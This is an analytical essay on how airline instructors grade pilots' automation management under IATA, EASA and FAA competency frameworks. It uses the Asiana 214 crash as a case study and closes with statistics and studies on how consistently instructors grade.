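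Application of procedures also overlaps with automation management. IATA lists a wrong entry in the flight management system under operating systems correctly (OB 1.4) and the status of the mode display under monitoring systems (OB 1.5). Workload management includes recovering from interruptions (OB 8.9), and IATA's example is a crew that will not break off a checklist and so fails to follow the glide slope. That is a flight path error caused by workload, and OB 3.4 would describe it about as well.

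Situation awareness is easier to separate from automation management. Under OB 3.6, a pilot checks whether the automation is doing what the crew told it to do. OB 7.4 covers checking information for gross errors, such as a wrongly typed waypoint that the autopilot would still fly to perfectly. The FAA calls this second check a reasonableness check and wants pilots to learn rules of thumb so they know roughly what a sensible answer looks like. It cites IATA work from 2015 in which pilots failed to notice 44% of the input and usage errors in one sample of reports. If time is short, the FAA suggests switching to a simpler, more conservative option instead of looking for the cause.

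Even so, IATA leaves OB 7.4 out of the 33 behaviours it considers critical for managing the flight path, although it includes five of the six automation behaviours. It gives two reasons: pilots on the proposed course have already demonstrated OB 7.4, and the behaviour addresses no new tasks or threats. The first reason applies equally to the other 72 behaviours, because the course assumes that pilots have already demonstrated all nine competencies. The omission matters more outside the cockpit, because an operator who doubts a software recommendation is doing something much closer to OB 7.4 than to watching for a mode change.

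A missed mode change could therefore count against at least seven competencies, depending on how it happened. In the table below, the examples for automation management and manual control come from IATA, and the other rows apply the wording of the behaviours IATA lists.

| How the pilot missed or mishandled the mode | Competency | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Left the autopilot on without checking the display | Automation management | OB 3.6 |
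| Flew by hand and followed the flight director in the wrong mode | Manual flight path management | OB 4.7 |
| Did not know what the mode does | Application of knowledge | OB 0.1 |
| Skipped a callout that the airline requires | Application of procedures | OB 1.3 |
| Read the mode but did not foresee the loss of speed | Situation awareness | OB 7.2 |
| Never returned to the display after an interruption | Workload management | OB 8.9 |
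| Noticed as pilot monitoring but did not press the point | Communication | OB 2.7 |

It is sensible to start with OB 3.6 or OB 4.7, because the instructor saw that behaviour, although its cause may emerge only in an oral assessment. Some overlap between competencies is deliberate, since IATA's *Competency Assessment and Evaluation for Pilots, Instructors and Evaluators* (2023), like ICAO, recommends observing them together. But for the same lapse, one instructor might mark a pilot down on three competencies and another on only one, so the grades depend heavily on how instructors turn behaviours into a grade.

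### Asiana 214, behaviour by behaviour

The Asiana crash at San Francisco in 2013 is a good test of these borders because a mode that nobody noticed was central to it. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) describes a crew flying a visual approach in good weather. They had accepted an instruction to keep 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway, and at that point they were well above the correct three-degree path.

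To descend faster, the pilot flying selected "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the autopilot panel. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which made the autothrottle switch to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed. He then lowered the nose. He, the pilot monitoring and the observer in the cockpit all missed the autothrottle's mode change.

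At 500 feet the aircraft was only slightly high and had just reached the correct speed of 137 knots. But its speed was falling quickly, its engines were at idle, and it was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute when about 700 would have kept it on the path. Under Asiana's procedures the pilots should have abandoned the landing. The crew realised at about 200 feet that they were low and slow. According to the NTSB's presentation on the accident, the pilot monitoring called "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots, and by then the aircraft could no longer climb away in time.

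The NTSB did not use the competency framework, so any match between its findings and the behaviours is an interpretation. The clearest failure is in OB 3.6, because nobody monitored the mode. OB 3.1 was missing when the pilot chose flight level change with a higher altitude set on the panel, and OB 3.3 was missing when the crew arrived too high. OB 3.2 was partly present, because the pilot saw that he was high and tried to correct it, but near the ground the crew noticed the deviation late and then waited before acting. The evidence on OB 3.4 is weaker. The pilot monitoring was probably changing the flaps when the other pilot selected flight level change, but setting flaps is part of the job.

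OB 3.5 is harder to apply here. When the automation did something unexpected, the pilot disconnected the autopilot and took over by hand. Airbus gives its pilots similar advice, to step down a level of automation, and an instructor watching only that moment might well have given him credit. His mistake was believing that the autothrottle would still control the speed.

His taking manual control also directly caused the mode change. From then on he was flying by hand with the autothrottle in HOLD. An instructor could put the missed mode under OB 4.7 as easily as OB 3.6. The pilot monitoring loosely followed an informal Asiana practice of switching both flight directors off and then one back on, but the two were never off at the same time. The NTSB found that if they had been, the autothrottle would have returned to its speed mode and held 137 knots.

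Much of the rest falls under other competencies. The pilot flying probably did not announce flight level change, which is a matter of procedures and communication. Continuing below 500 feet was a failure of decision-making, and missing the trend in speed was a failure of situation awareness. The pilot monitoring was an experienced 777 captain on his first flight as an instructor, and the NTSB judged his supervision inadequate.

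The behaviours are less useful for recording why this happened. The pilot flying misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle work together, and an instructor could record that knowledge gap under OB 0.1. But the NTSB also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described the systems inadequately. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association quotes NTSB member Sumwalt as saying that a pilot could understand the logic by piecing the documents together, but that nobody had presented it clearly to this pilot. A grade for the pilot would not reveal that the manual was poor, that the crew were tired, or that Boeing had designed the low-speed alert for cruise and not for landing.

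Asiana's automation policy also contributed. The airline emphasised full use of automation and did not encourage its pilots to fly by hand on normal flights. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that this was the pilot's first visual approach in a real 777 without an electronic glide slope to follow. The NTSB thought that with more manual practice he would most likely have noticed the speed falling and added power. It recommended that Asiana allow more manual flight in training and normal operations. That recommendation fits awkwardly with a framework that grades manual flying and automation management separately, because the accident began with a misunderstood automatic mode.

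### One competency or two

Grading manual flying and automation management separately is useful because a pilot can be good at one and poor at the other. IATA worries that pilots' manual skills are deteriorating because they fly by hand so little. If instructors gave one grade for both, most of the evidence would come from automated flight, and competent use of the autopilot could hide poor handling. With two grades, an airline also knows what to train. A pilot who reads modes well but overcontrols the aircraft needs different practice from one who flies smoothly but misses mode changes.

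The FAA starts instead from the flight path, and treats manual control, automated systems and any mixture of the two as tools for managing it. It considers the pilot flying to be always in control of the aircraft, whether the autopilot is on or off. A policy that deals only with automation can lead crews to treat the flight path as the automation's responsibility, when it should stay with the pilots. The circular defines manual flight broadly, as any time the pilot physically controls pitch, roll, yaw or thrust, even with some automation on. This definition describes the last minutes of the Asiana flight better than simply calling them manual or automated.

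The FAA also objects to the term "levels of automation", which implies a single scale from less to more. The autopilot, autothrottle and flight director can each be on or off, which gives eight combinations before anyone chooses a mode. An aircraft with the autopilot on and the autothrottle off is not clearly at a higher or lower level than one with the reverse. The FAA therefore recommends that airlines define only the two extremes, everything on and everything off, and otherwise teach pilots which combination suits which situation. It concedes that levels may be useful for communication, and its own training advice refers to "combinations/levels".

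OB 3.5 still asks for an "appropriate level" of automation, and Airbus and Boeing use similar language. The FAA is right that "level" is imprecise, but IATA could easily fix this by asking pilots to choose a suitable combination of systems and modes, leaving the rest of the behaviour unchanged. The objection therefore does not show that the whole competency is a mistake.

The FAA and IATA are closer than they first appear on whether managing automation is a separate skill. In *New FAA Guidance Seeks To Unify Pilot Competencies*, Broderick described the FAA's draft as bringing abilities that people often treat as independent into one framework. The final circular still has separate chapters on manual flight, automated systems, monitoring and energy, but it includes a warning not to read any of them in isolation. IATA holds that managing the flight path takes all nine competencies. Its model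 policy for airlines calls manual and automated methods tools for the pilot, in almost the same words the FAA uses. The two organisations still disagree mainly about whether instructors should grade manual and automated flying separately.

In a July 2025 working paper for ICAO's Assembly, the United States and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) went further and called for the pilot competencies to be reconsidered. They based this partly on ICAO Circular 361, a study of automation that raised concerns about how airlines treat automated and manual flight in training and operations. They argue that these findings affect the definitions of some competencies, but they do not say how the definitions should change. Their paper therefore supports reviewing the split more strongly than it supports any particular replacement.

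The paper also says that ICAO's approach "confuses what is desired with what is observable". The automation behaviours partly support this criticism. An instructor can see a pilot look at the mode display and hear a callout, but OB 3.6 requires the pilot to monitor "effectively", and OB 3.1, 3.2 and 3.5 all use the word "appropriate". The instructor has to judge what counts as effective or appropriate, so two instructors who saw the same thing could disagree. Studies of grading can test whether they do in practice.

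A compromise would be to keep separate behaviours for handling the aircraft and for choosing modes, which are different skills, but to assess monitoring once, whether the pilot or the autopilot is flying. That would remove most of the duplication between the two lists and settle where a missed mode change belongs. It would also move the framework closer to the FAA's view while keeping the separate evidence on manual skill.

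### Fatal accidents and automation dependency

The accident record is one reason not to draw too sharp a line between automated and manual flight. IATA counts 270 fatal accidents between 2005 and 2025. In 108 of them the crew lost control in flight, and in 63 they flew a controllable aircraft into the ground or water. Of the 35 fatal accidents from 2020 to 2025, seven were in the first category and six in the second, fewer than half in total, although IATA says the two still account for most fatal accidents. The most common crew errors were failures to follow procedures, poor manual handling and wrong automation settings.

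In the recent accidents, analysts found automation management and manual control deficient, but they found deficiencies even more often in communication, leadership and teamwork, problem-solving and decision-making, and situation awareness. IATA concludes that airlines should train human performance broadly rather than concentrate on handling and automation.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the ranking should be read with caution. Thirty-five accidents is a small number, and analysts who know that an aircraft crashed may find poor communication they would have overlooked on a flight that landed safely. IATA offers no comparison with ordinary flights. It has classified accidents by these competencies only since 2022, and its analysts face the same unclear boundaries between competencies that instructors do. Classifying a missed mode change under situation awareness, for example, reduces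 the share of accidents blamed on automation management. The figures are better evidence that automation problems rarely occur alone than that automation management matters less than teamwork. Asiana 214 fits that pattern, since the crew fell short in almost every competency on the list at some point in the approach.

Circular 361 identifies automation dependency as a continuing safety problem worldwide. The term means that pilots accept what the automation does without adequately checking that it matches what they expect. IATA says the causes include airline policies, regulators' practices and pilots' declining confidence in their own flying.

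According to IATA, analysts cannot measure pilots' dependency on automation directly, so they infer it from three kinds of evidence. Indicators include poor monitoring of airspeed or altitude. Contributors include a policy that requires automation and gives pilots few chances to fly by hand. Consequences include pilots' reluctance to fly manually because they think their skills have faded.

At least two of the three were present at Asiana. The crew did not monitor the airspeed, and the airline discouraged manual flight. The pilot flying was also nervous about the visual approach, although that could reflect his lack of experience with it. After a full investigation, the NTSB listed reliance on automation alongside expectation, workload and fatigue, but did not say how much each contributed. An instructor has far less evidence. A pilot who fails to check the airspeed in the simulator may trust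 the autothrottle too much or may have slept badly, and a low grade for OB 3.6 would not distinguish between the two. Only a pattern over several sessions, including how the pilot copes when the automation is off, could make dependency the more likely explanation.

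## How instructors grade automation management

An airline can see such a pattern only if its instructors grade the competency consistently. EASA recommends a four-step procedure that trainers call ORCA: observe, record, classify and assess. Under EASA's *Oversight guidance for the transition to EBT Implementation (Baseline)* (2025), instructors assign the grade at the end of the last step, after working out why the pilot did well or badly.

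### From notes to causes

During the simulator session, the instructor watches the pilots and takes short notes, usually by hand, and leaves the analysis for later. EASA's non-binding *EBT Manual* (2024) limits the notes to performance above or below the norm. This keeps the instructor's attention on the cockpit. But an instructor who later has to judge how often a pilot did something must rely partly on memory, because the notes leave out the many times the pilot did it correctly.

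After the session, the instructor matches each note to an observable behaviour (OB), and so to a competency. A note that the pilot spotted a failed altitude capture would go under OB 3.6, the behaviour for monitoring the automation. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *GM2 ORO.FC.231(d)(1) Evidence-based training*, the behaviours "should simply link the observed performance to the competency" and are not a checklist. An instructor who ticked off the six automation behaviours one by one would mark a pilot down for behaviours the flight never called for, and would count a trivial lapse the same as a serious one.

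The instructor then looks for causes with the pilots in a debriefing, which EASA recommends should last at least an hour. Suppose a distracted captain forgets several times to switch on the anti-ice system. The cause is normally poor workload management, but instructors new to EBT tend to give a low grade for application of procedures, as they would in a traditional check. That would be right only if the captain did not know the procedure. Every competency includes some knowledge, so an instructor who keeps asking why could trace almost any mistake to a lack of knowledge. EASA therefore wants instructors to know when to stop asking.

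Some instructors choose a grade first and then look for behaviours to justify it, so their expectations of the pilot can decide the result. EASA suggests that airlines catch this by placing observers in a few simulator sessions each year, or by using software that takes the instructor through the grading steps in order.

### The five word pictures

The instructor chooses a grade by comparing the pilot's performance with five standard sentences, called word pictures. The UK CAA gives a set for each competency under the VENN model, the grading method that European guidance also recommends. To earn a 3, for example, a pilot has to show many of the behaviours regularly when the situation calls for them, and the flight has to stay safe. The table breaks all five word pictures for automation management into their parts.

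| Grade | How well the pilot managed the automation | How many behaviours | How often | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | In an exemplary manner | Almost all, to a high standard | Always | Better safety, effectiveness and efficiency |
| 4 | Effectively | Most | Regularly | Safe operation |
| 3 | Adequately | Many | Regularly | Safe operation |
| 2 | At the minimum acceptable level | Some | Only occasionally | No unsafe situation |
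| 1 | Ineffectively | Hardly any | Rarely | Unsafe situation |

IATA uses the same three factors and explains what each one is for. The number of behaviours shows whether the pilot has acquired the competency, and their frequency shows how robust it is. The outcome shows whether the competency worked as a countermeasure to threats and errors. All the word pictures include the condition "when required", so instructors don't mark a pilot down for not correcting a deviation on a flight where none occurred.

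Grades 4 and 3 differ only in their labels, "effectively" and "adequately", and in the use of "most" for grade 4 and "many" for grade 3. Automation management has six behaviours, and the word pictures don't define "most" or "many" numerically, so a pilot who regularly showed four of the six could receive either grade. The 2024 version of IATA's table, which the Spanish pilots' professional body COPAC (2026) reproduces in a handout, makes the distinction slightly clearer. At grade 4, "regularly" means very often, and "safe" means a more proactive level of safety, but instructors still have to distinguish "regularly" from "very often".

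The distinction matters less to most pilots than to an airline following trends across its fleet, because either grade is good enough to keep flying. It can matter to a pilot who wants to teach, because IATA's *Evidence-Based Training Implementation Guide* (2024) suggests a standard of 4 in workload management for instructors and 3 for other pilots. EASA advises airlines that prefer a four-point scale to merge grades 4 and 5 and leave grades 1 and 2 unchanged, because those two are key in EBT.

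Grade 3 is the competency standard in IATA's 2026 example course on flight path management. Pilots must reach it in all nine competencies, in a top-level full-flight simulator and without the instructor's help. The conditions include combinations such as a jammed stabiliser in clear weather with little wind, or a minor defect in severe icing.

A pilot can get some grades below 3 and still pass. In one of EASA's examples, a pilot with three 2s and six 3s is competent overall, while another with a single 1 is not.

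### What each phase of a module can show

IATA describes a three-year programme of six modules, each normally with two four-hour simulator sessions. The first session covers evaluation and manoeuvres training, and the second covers scenario-based training. What an instructor can grade depends on which of these three phases is under way.

In the evaluation, the instructor grades each competency on the whole flight. In the manoeuvres training, the instructor may reset the simulator repeatedly so that the pilots can practise a demanding exercise. These exercises use only a few competencies, so the instructor grades those and leaves the rest blank. If the pilots fly all the exercises by hand, automation management would normally stay blank. The grades at the end of the module come from the scenario-based training, the longest phase. EASA treats that phase as training rather than a second test,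 so its grades show how far a pilot has progressed.

A blank means that the programme's designers deliberately gave the instructor no chance to see a competency. "Not observed" means that the instructor should have been able to assess it but could not, perhaps because an early autopilot failure left the crew flying by hand. The UK CAA expects instructors to use "not observed" only exceptionally, for one or two competencies in an evaluation. Frequent use suggests that the scenario is badly designed or that the instructor needs more training. IATA uses the abbreviation N/O differently, for a competency already excluded as irrelevant in the instructor's guidance, so an airline that draws on both sources has to define the term.

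Neither entry means that the pilot failed to do something. If the autopilot does not capture an altitude and the pilot does not notice, the instructor has observed a monitoring failure. But "not observed" applies only to a whole competency. On a flight where every mode engaged as expected, an instructor could still grade automation management from the pilot's choice of modes and handling of distractions. The pilot might get a 4 even though nothing had tested whether they would notice an unexpected mode change. An airline could see that this was untested only if its instructors also recorded the individual behaviours, which IATA lists as a more detailed level of grading data.

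Scenario designers could close the gap by programming a mode problem into the evaluation. An instructor can also create one by sitting in a pilot's seat and making deliberate mistakes, but EASA excludes this kind of instruction from any assessment. A pilot who catches the instructor's wrong mode selection therefore gets useful practice but no credit for it.

Instructors use low grades in the evaluation to decide what the pilot works on for the rest of the module. If the pilot created an unsafe situation but then reaches the standard through training in the same module, the instructor need not record a 1. If the pilot does not reach the standard, the grade is 1, and under EASA's guidance the pilot does not return to line flying until further training brings their performance to an acceptable level.

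Under a sample policy from IATA, a pilot needs tailored training after any grade of 1, or after two consecutive 2s in the same competency. A single 2 is enough if the instructor doubts that the pilot will reach a 3 next time. For most pilots, the difference between a 2 and a 3 therefore matters more in practice than the difference between a 3 and a 4.

### From raw notes to a grade: an example

In a hypothetical evaluation phase, a first officer is flying with the autopilot on. Air traffic control changes the runway during the descent, and the cabin crew call just before the aircraft should level off at 6,000 feet. The instructor makes three notes about automation and classifies them as follows.

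| Instructor's note | Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Rwy change. Heading mode at once, reprogrammed later." | OB 3.5, choosing level and mode | Shown well |
| "Cabin call. No alt capture, missed it. PM called. 300 ft low, A/P off, back in 15 s. No traffic." | OB 3.6, monitoring automation | Missed |
| | OB 3.4, coping with distractions | Missed |
| | OB 3.2, correcting deviations | Shown, after a prompt |
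| "Approach mode dropped out. Called it, re-armed." | OB 3.6, monitoring automation | Shown well |

The instructor has no notes on using suitable systems (OB 3.1) or flying efficiently (OB 3.3), so takes both as normal. In the debriefing, the first officer admits to having assumed that altitude capture would engage but explains how it works, so knowledge was not the problem. The interruption also counts as evidence on workload management, which the instructor grades separately.

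An instructor can choose the grade by elimination, as EASA does in a similar example about a crew that selects the wrong altitude and flies through the correct one. The first officer recovered quickly and the outcome was not unsafe, so the grade cannot be 1. It cannot be 5 either, because the performance was not exemplary. A 4 is doubtful because the aircraft left its altitude when the pilot missed behaviours that the situation required. The instructor chooses 3 over 2 because the recovery was prompt and the rest of the flight went well.

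An instructor who saw the same flight and agreed about what happened, but used IATA's method, would probably give a 2. IATA rates the number of behaviours, their frequency and the outcome separately, and the lowest of the three ratings is the grade. The first officer showed many behaviours and showed them regularly, so number and frequency each get a 3. But the safety margin shrank briefly, so the outcome gets a 2. Under IATA's sample policy, another 2 for automation management in the next module would lead to tailored training.

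### When behaviour and outcome disagree

The word pictures pair good behaviour with good outcomes. The two usually go together, but a pilot can show few of the behaviours and still have an uneventful flight. For example, a captain might engage the autopilot, hardly look at the mode display and make none of the callouts the airline requires, yet every mode works and the aircraft lands normally. The behaviour matches grade 1, but the outcome matches grade 3. EASA's process of elimination rules out a 1 because nothing unsafe happened, so the captain gets a 2 and passes. Under IATA's rule, the lowest rating decides the grade, so the captain gets a 1 and goes for training. IATA's rule gives the better result here because the flight's safety depended on the automation working, and the captain did little to make sure that it did.

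Suppose a pilot shows most of the behaviours throughout the flight but misses one automatic mode change close to the ground. The speed decays, and the aircraft nearly stalls before the crew recover. Another pilot misses the same change at high altitude, where the aircraft loses a few knots and the crew have plenty of time to notice. The first pilot gets a 1 under IATA's rule, and also under EASA's guidance unless training in the same module corrects the problem. The second might get a 3, although the two pilots' monitoring differed only in when the lapse occurred.

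Both organisations protect pilots against some kinds of bad luck. IATA counts an outcome only if it relates to the competency being graded, so a near-collision caused by a simulated controller should not lower a grade for automation management. An unsafe situation means an unacceptable loss of safety margin, whether or not it ends in damage. EASA gives a 1 for knowingly continuing an unstable approach to landing, even if the landing goes well, unless an emergency such as an uncontained fire justified it. These rules reduce the role of luck, but they do not help a pilot whose single lapse came at the worst moment.

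### Whether the outcome should count

Outcomes should count mainly because airlines train these competencies to keep flights safe. A pilot can make every callout on cue while the aircraft gets dangerously slow, and a grade that ignored the speed would reward the pilot just for making the callouts. Outcomes are also easier to see, since an instructor can read a 300-foot deviation off the simulator's record but has to infer whether a pilot understood the mode display.

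Outcomes also partly reflect skill. In one of EASA's examples, a crew selects the wrong altitude but realises the mistake before the aircraft reaches the correct one. That crew can still get up to a 4 for procedures, while a crew that flies through the correct altitude before recovering would usually get at most a 3. The first crew did better because they were more alert.

However, the outcome depends on much that the pilot does not control. In the worked example, the pilot monitoring called the missed capture. With a less attentive colleague, the first officer might have gone 1,000 feet low and received a 1 for the same lapse. The scenario also matters, since a mistake that is harmless in an empty sky is dangerous near other traffic. A competency is supposed to predict how a pilot will perform on later flights, when the colleague and the traffic will be different.

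Automation makes the problem worse because it nearly always works. A flight will usually end safely even if the pilot checks nothing, so a safe outcome is weak evidence of good monitoring. Instructors may also be prone to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision more harshly after learning that it ended badly. An instructor with this bias would in effect count the outcome twice, once in its own right and again when deciding how many behaviours the pilot had shown.

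Grading what could have happened would make grades depend less on luck. EASA advises instructors to avoid this where possible and to grade what did happen. IATA allows the words "could have led to" in limited settings such as a classroom, where no real outcome is possible, or when needed to keep the outcome tied to the competency being graded. EASA's caution is understandable because two instructors can easily imagine different outcomes from the same mistake. But a pilot who escapes a bad outcome only because a colleague spoke up has a training need that EASA's approach can understate.

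Outcomes are a sound basis for deciding who needs training, but a poor measure of how well someone monitors. An airline has good reason to retrain a pilot who nearly stalled the aircraft, however well the rest of the flight went, but much less reason to think better of a pilot because nothing went wrong. Under IATA's rule, a good outcome can never lift a grade above what the behaviours earned. A fairer scheme would keep that limit, grade the behaviours on their own, and record an unsafe outcome separately as a reason for training. IATA already leaves the outcome out of the grade in sessions for practising physical skills, where the instructor handles the threats, so the method can work without it.

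### How airlines align their instructors

Airlines use two processes to help instructors grade alike. Standardisation teaches them the method, and concordance assurance checks whether they apply it consistently. In EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-ORO* (2021), a new EBT instructor takes a course of at least 14 hours. It can include videos of pilots at different levels, to teach the instructor to tell a performance below the minimum (grade 1) from one that is just acceptable (grade 2). The instructor then runs part of a real module while a qualified assessor watches.

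After that, instructors have refresher and concordance training every year and a new assessment every three years. They must also conduct six evaluations or scenario-based training phases in each three-year period to stay in practice.

In a concordance exercise, the airline has a group of instructors grade the same video or written case independently. A core group of instructors has already agreed on the correct grades. For each competency, the airline can then measure how much the instructors' grades vary and how far each instructor is from the agreed grade. The instructors also compare the causes they identified, since two people may give the same grade for different reasons.

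EASA wants the material to cover every competency at two or more levels of performance within three years, without showing any instructor the same case twice. Ideally, a video includes the debriefing as well as the flight. Grades from ordinary sessions are harder to use because each instructor has seen different pilots on different flights. EASA suggests several statistics for measuring agreement between instructors but sets no minimum score.

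The results can reveal several grading habits, including two that EASA has nicknamed "the butcher", for instructors who grade too strictly, and "Santa Claus", for those who grade too generously. Other instructors give nearly everyone a 3, or give too many 1s and 5s. An instructor whose grades stay far from the agreed ones should have focused training before assessing pilots again, but the airline first has to find out why they differ, because an instructor whose everyday grades look harsh may be working mostly with pilots who already need remedial training.

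European airlines have to run these checks before they can rely fully on EBT and replace their own proficiency checks with EBT modules. EASA first expects an airline to have spent three years on a mixed programme, which combines EBT with traditional checks, and to show two years of concordance assurance.

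## Whether the grades are reliable and valid

An airline can use concordance data to show that its instructors grade alike. But instructors who agree closely could still be basing all nine competency grades on a pilot's general polish. And even if automation management is a separate ability that they measure well, training pilots in it might not change how they fly. The evidence is strongest on agreement between instructors, weaker on whether the competencies are distinct, and weakest on whether the training improves flying.

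### How to measure agreement

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the percentage of pilots who get the same grade from two instructors. It can be high simply because nearly everyone gets the same grade. Suppose two instructors watch recordings of the same 100 pilots. Each grades ten pilots below standard, and they agree on 86.

| | B: below standard | B: at or above standard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
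| Instructor A: below standard | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Instructor A: at or above standard | 7 | 83 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Some of that agreement would happen by luck. If each instructor drew ten names out of a hat, the chance that both would draw a particular pilot is 0.1 × 0.1, and the chance that neither would is 0.9 × 0.9. Together these make 0.82, so the instructors would agree on about 82 pilots without watching anything. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement they achieved beyond that level and divides it by the most they could have achieved:

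κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa of 0.22 for the pilots' grades means that when one instructor grades a pilot below standard, another does the same only three times in ten.

Kappa also depends on how common each grade is. If both instructors had graded half the pilots below standard, the same 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72. Kappas from two airlines can therefore be compared only if their pilots get a similar mix of grades. On a five-point scale, analysts often use a weighted kappa, which treats a 3 against a 4 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 4.

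The intraclass correlation treats grades as numbers. It estimates how much of the variation in grades comes from real differences between pilots:

ICC = σ²(pilots) / [σ²(pilots) + σ²(instructors) + σ²(error)]

The instructor term measures how much instructors differ in strictness, and the error term covers everything else. Suppose one instructor gives four pilots a 2, 3, 3 and 4, and another gives the same pilots a 3, 4, 4 and 5. They rank the pilots identically, so a version of the statistic that ignores strictness comes to 1, while the version above comes to 0.57. An airline needs the lower figure, because an instructor's strictness can decide whether a pilot gets a 3 or a 2, and only a 2 counts towards extra training.

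EASA lists all three statistics among an airline's options. Raw agreement alone would be a poor choice for automation management, because the grades bunch together. Ramsdale, Lintott and colleagues (2024) report the grades of one airline's captains in *Standardised metrics and methods for instructor concordance assurance*, a consultants' report for EASA. For automation management, 79.5% got a 3, 20.5% got a 4, and nobody got a 1 or a 2. Two instructors who assigned grades at random in those proportions would agree on about 67% of captains, so 80% agreement would mean a kappa of only 0.39.

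Because no captain was graded below 3, these grades also provide no evidence on whether instructors agree about who is below standard in automation management. Ramsdale and colleagues suggest looking for biased instructors among the 3s and 4s, where the data are, and inferring that the same bias affects the whole scale. That may be right, but an instructor who is generous with high grades could still be strict in judging whether a captain is safe.

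### What studies of instructors have found

At first sight, the grades for automation management seem relatively reliable. Ramsdale and colleagues compared how often each instructor gave a 4 in each competency, and found that instructors differed less on automation management, manual control and knowledge than on communication. Their explanation is that technical competencies leave more objective evidence, such as heading, speed and altitude.

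Part of this advantage is arithmetic, because the share of 4s would vary between instructors by luck even if they all applied the same standard. The standard deviation would be √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the overall share of 4s and n is the number of pilots each instructor grades. With 30 captains each, that is about 7 percentage points for automation management and 9 for communication, where 44.3% of captains got a 4. The rest of the difference may be real, but altitude and speed show little about a pilot's monitoring while the autopilot is on.

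A small study suggests that monitoring could be one of the harder skills to grade. Gontar and Hoermann (2015), in *Reliability of Instructor Pilots' Non-Technical Skills Ratings*, analysed how two instructors rated 12 pilots on a full-flight simulator mission. Agreement ranged from poor to excellent depending on the skill. The instructors rated social skills more reliably than cognitive ones, and their ratings were more reliable when workload was high. Monitoring the automation is mostly cognitive, and it is most likely to lapse on a quiet flight. The study was a pretest and did not cover automation management as such, so it gives reason to check whether that skill is graded reliably but does not prove that it isn't.

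Instructors don't always agree with themselves, either. In the same pretest, test-retest reliability averaged 0.6. In *Utilising Video Recordings to Assess Student Pilot Performance* (Moncion, Cao and colleagues, 2026), five instructors graded student pilots during a simulated flight and again from a video of it. On a four-point scale, 60% of the grades stayed the same, 20.4% changed slightly and 19.6% changed substantially, including 4.2% that moved to or from the failing mark. Some of the changes may have come from details the camera missed. If so, the videos airlines use in concordance exercises could have the same problem, since a camera can miss a pilot's glance at the mode display.

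The reliability of a grade may depend more on how specific the question is than on whether the skill is technical. The FAA's *Reliability of CRM Evaluations* describes research by George Mason University at a regional and a major airline. CRM, or crew resource management, covers skills such as communication, teamwork and decision-making. Evaluators mostly graded these skills in detail, within particular events of a simulated flight, and some of the results were as reliable as those for technical performance. *The NOTECHS+*, a paper on a short rating scale for non-technical skills, summarises a similar finding by Brannick and colleagues. Two US Navy instructors watched 45 recordings of helicopter crews in a simulator, and they agreed more closely on specific behaviours and events than on broad CRM skills. For automation, this suggests that instructors would agree more on whether a pilot caught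 a failed altitude capture than on how well the pilot monitored overall.

The largest recent set of figures comes from conavitra, a company whose business is concordance. In Halldale's *EATS Data* (2025), conavitra's Frank Steiner presents 2,662 ratings that trained instructors gave to standard videos. Where the airline's own standard put at least one competency at 1 or 2, only 67.7% of instructors gave the pilot a 1 or 2 in any competency, whether or not it was the right one. Where the standard put every competency at 3 or above, 28.2% of instructors found a training need.

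Those error rates would matter a great deal in a normal group of pilots. If ten of 100 pilots needed training by the airline's standard, instructors with Steiner's error rates would identify about seven of them, along with 25 of the other 90. Only about one in five of the pilots they sent for training would need it.

Low grades are evidently rarer in real sessions than on videos. In the airline that Ramsdale and colleagues describe, at most about 4% of captains received a grade below 3 in any of the nine competencies. The two sets of data come from different settings, and people who make training videos probably choose borderline performances. But instructors may also find it easier to give a low grade to an actor than to a colleague who will face the consequences. Agreement on videos is therefore useful evidence of whether instructors understand the scale, but weaker evidence of how they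 use it in the simulator.

One exercise shows how much depends on where an airline draws the line. Ramsdale and colleagues report how closely instructors matched grades that an expert group had set for a recorded session:

| Competency | Expert grade | Instructors who gave that grade | Instructors who gave a 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application of procedures | 2 | 46.4% | 56.9% |
| Communication | 1 | 50.4% | 97.3% |
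| Application of knowledge | 3 | 73.9% | Not stated |

Nearly all the instructors gave the pilot a 1 or a 2 for communication, but half missed the 1 that would have kept this pilot from flying until further training. The report is therefore too generous when it concludes from these grades that instructors clearly identified the risk. On procedures, 43% saw no training need.

The same report proposes a target of 95% agreement on whether a pilot is competent. This is demanding if the videos include plenty of incompetent pilots. It would mean very little in ordinary sessions, because two instructors who each failed 2% of pilots at random would agree on 96% of them.

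Instructors can also agree closely on a grade and all be wrong. The Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) advised EASA on concordance and grading while EASA was writing its rules, according to EASA's *Update of ORO.FC* (2018). NLR's *Develop an ICAP programme that serves you and your instructors* distinguishes agreement between instructors from alignment with the company's standard, because a whole group can be too lenient. The UK CAA's *GM2 ORO.FC.231(d)(2) Evidence-based training* therefore has airlines compare grades with the criteria of the traditional licence check. Those criteria are a sensible outside check on grades for manual flying but a weak one on grades for monitoring, because an autopilot can meet them even when the pilots aren't watching it.

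Healthcare has similar difficulties. Smith, McColgan-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond reliability*, describe agreement as generally poor across healthcare's systems for rating behaviour. They also point out that a reliability figure describes the rating tool, not any one rater's competence. Their tests of individual raters included whether each could rank performances correctly and whether each was too strict or too lenient. An airline could test its instructors on automation management in the same way, by asking them to grade three recordings in which crews notice a mode change at once, late or never.

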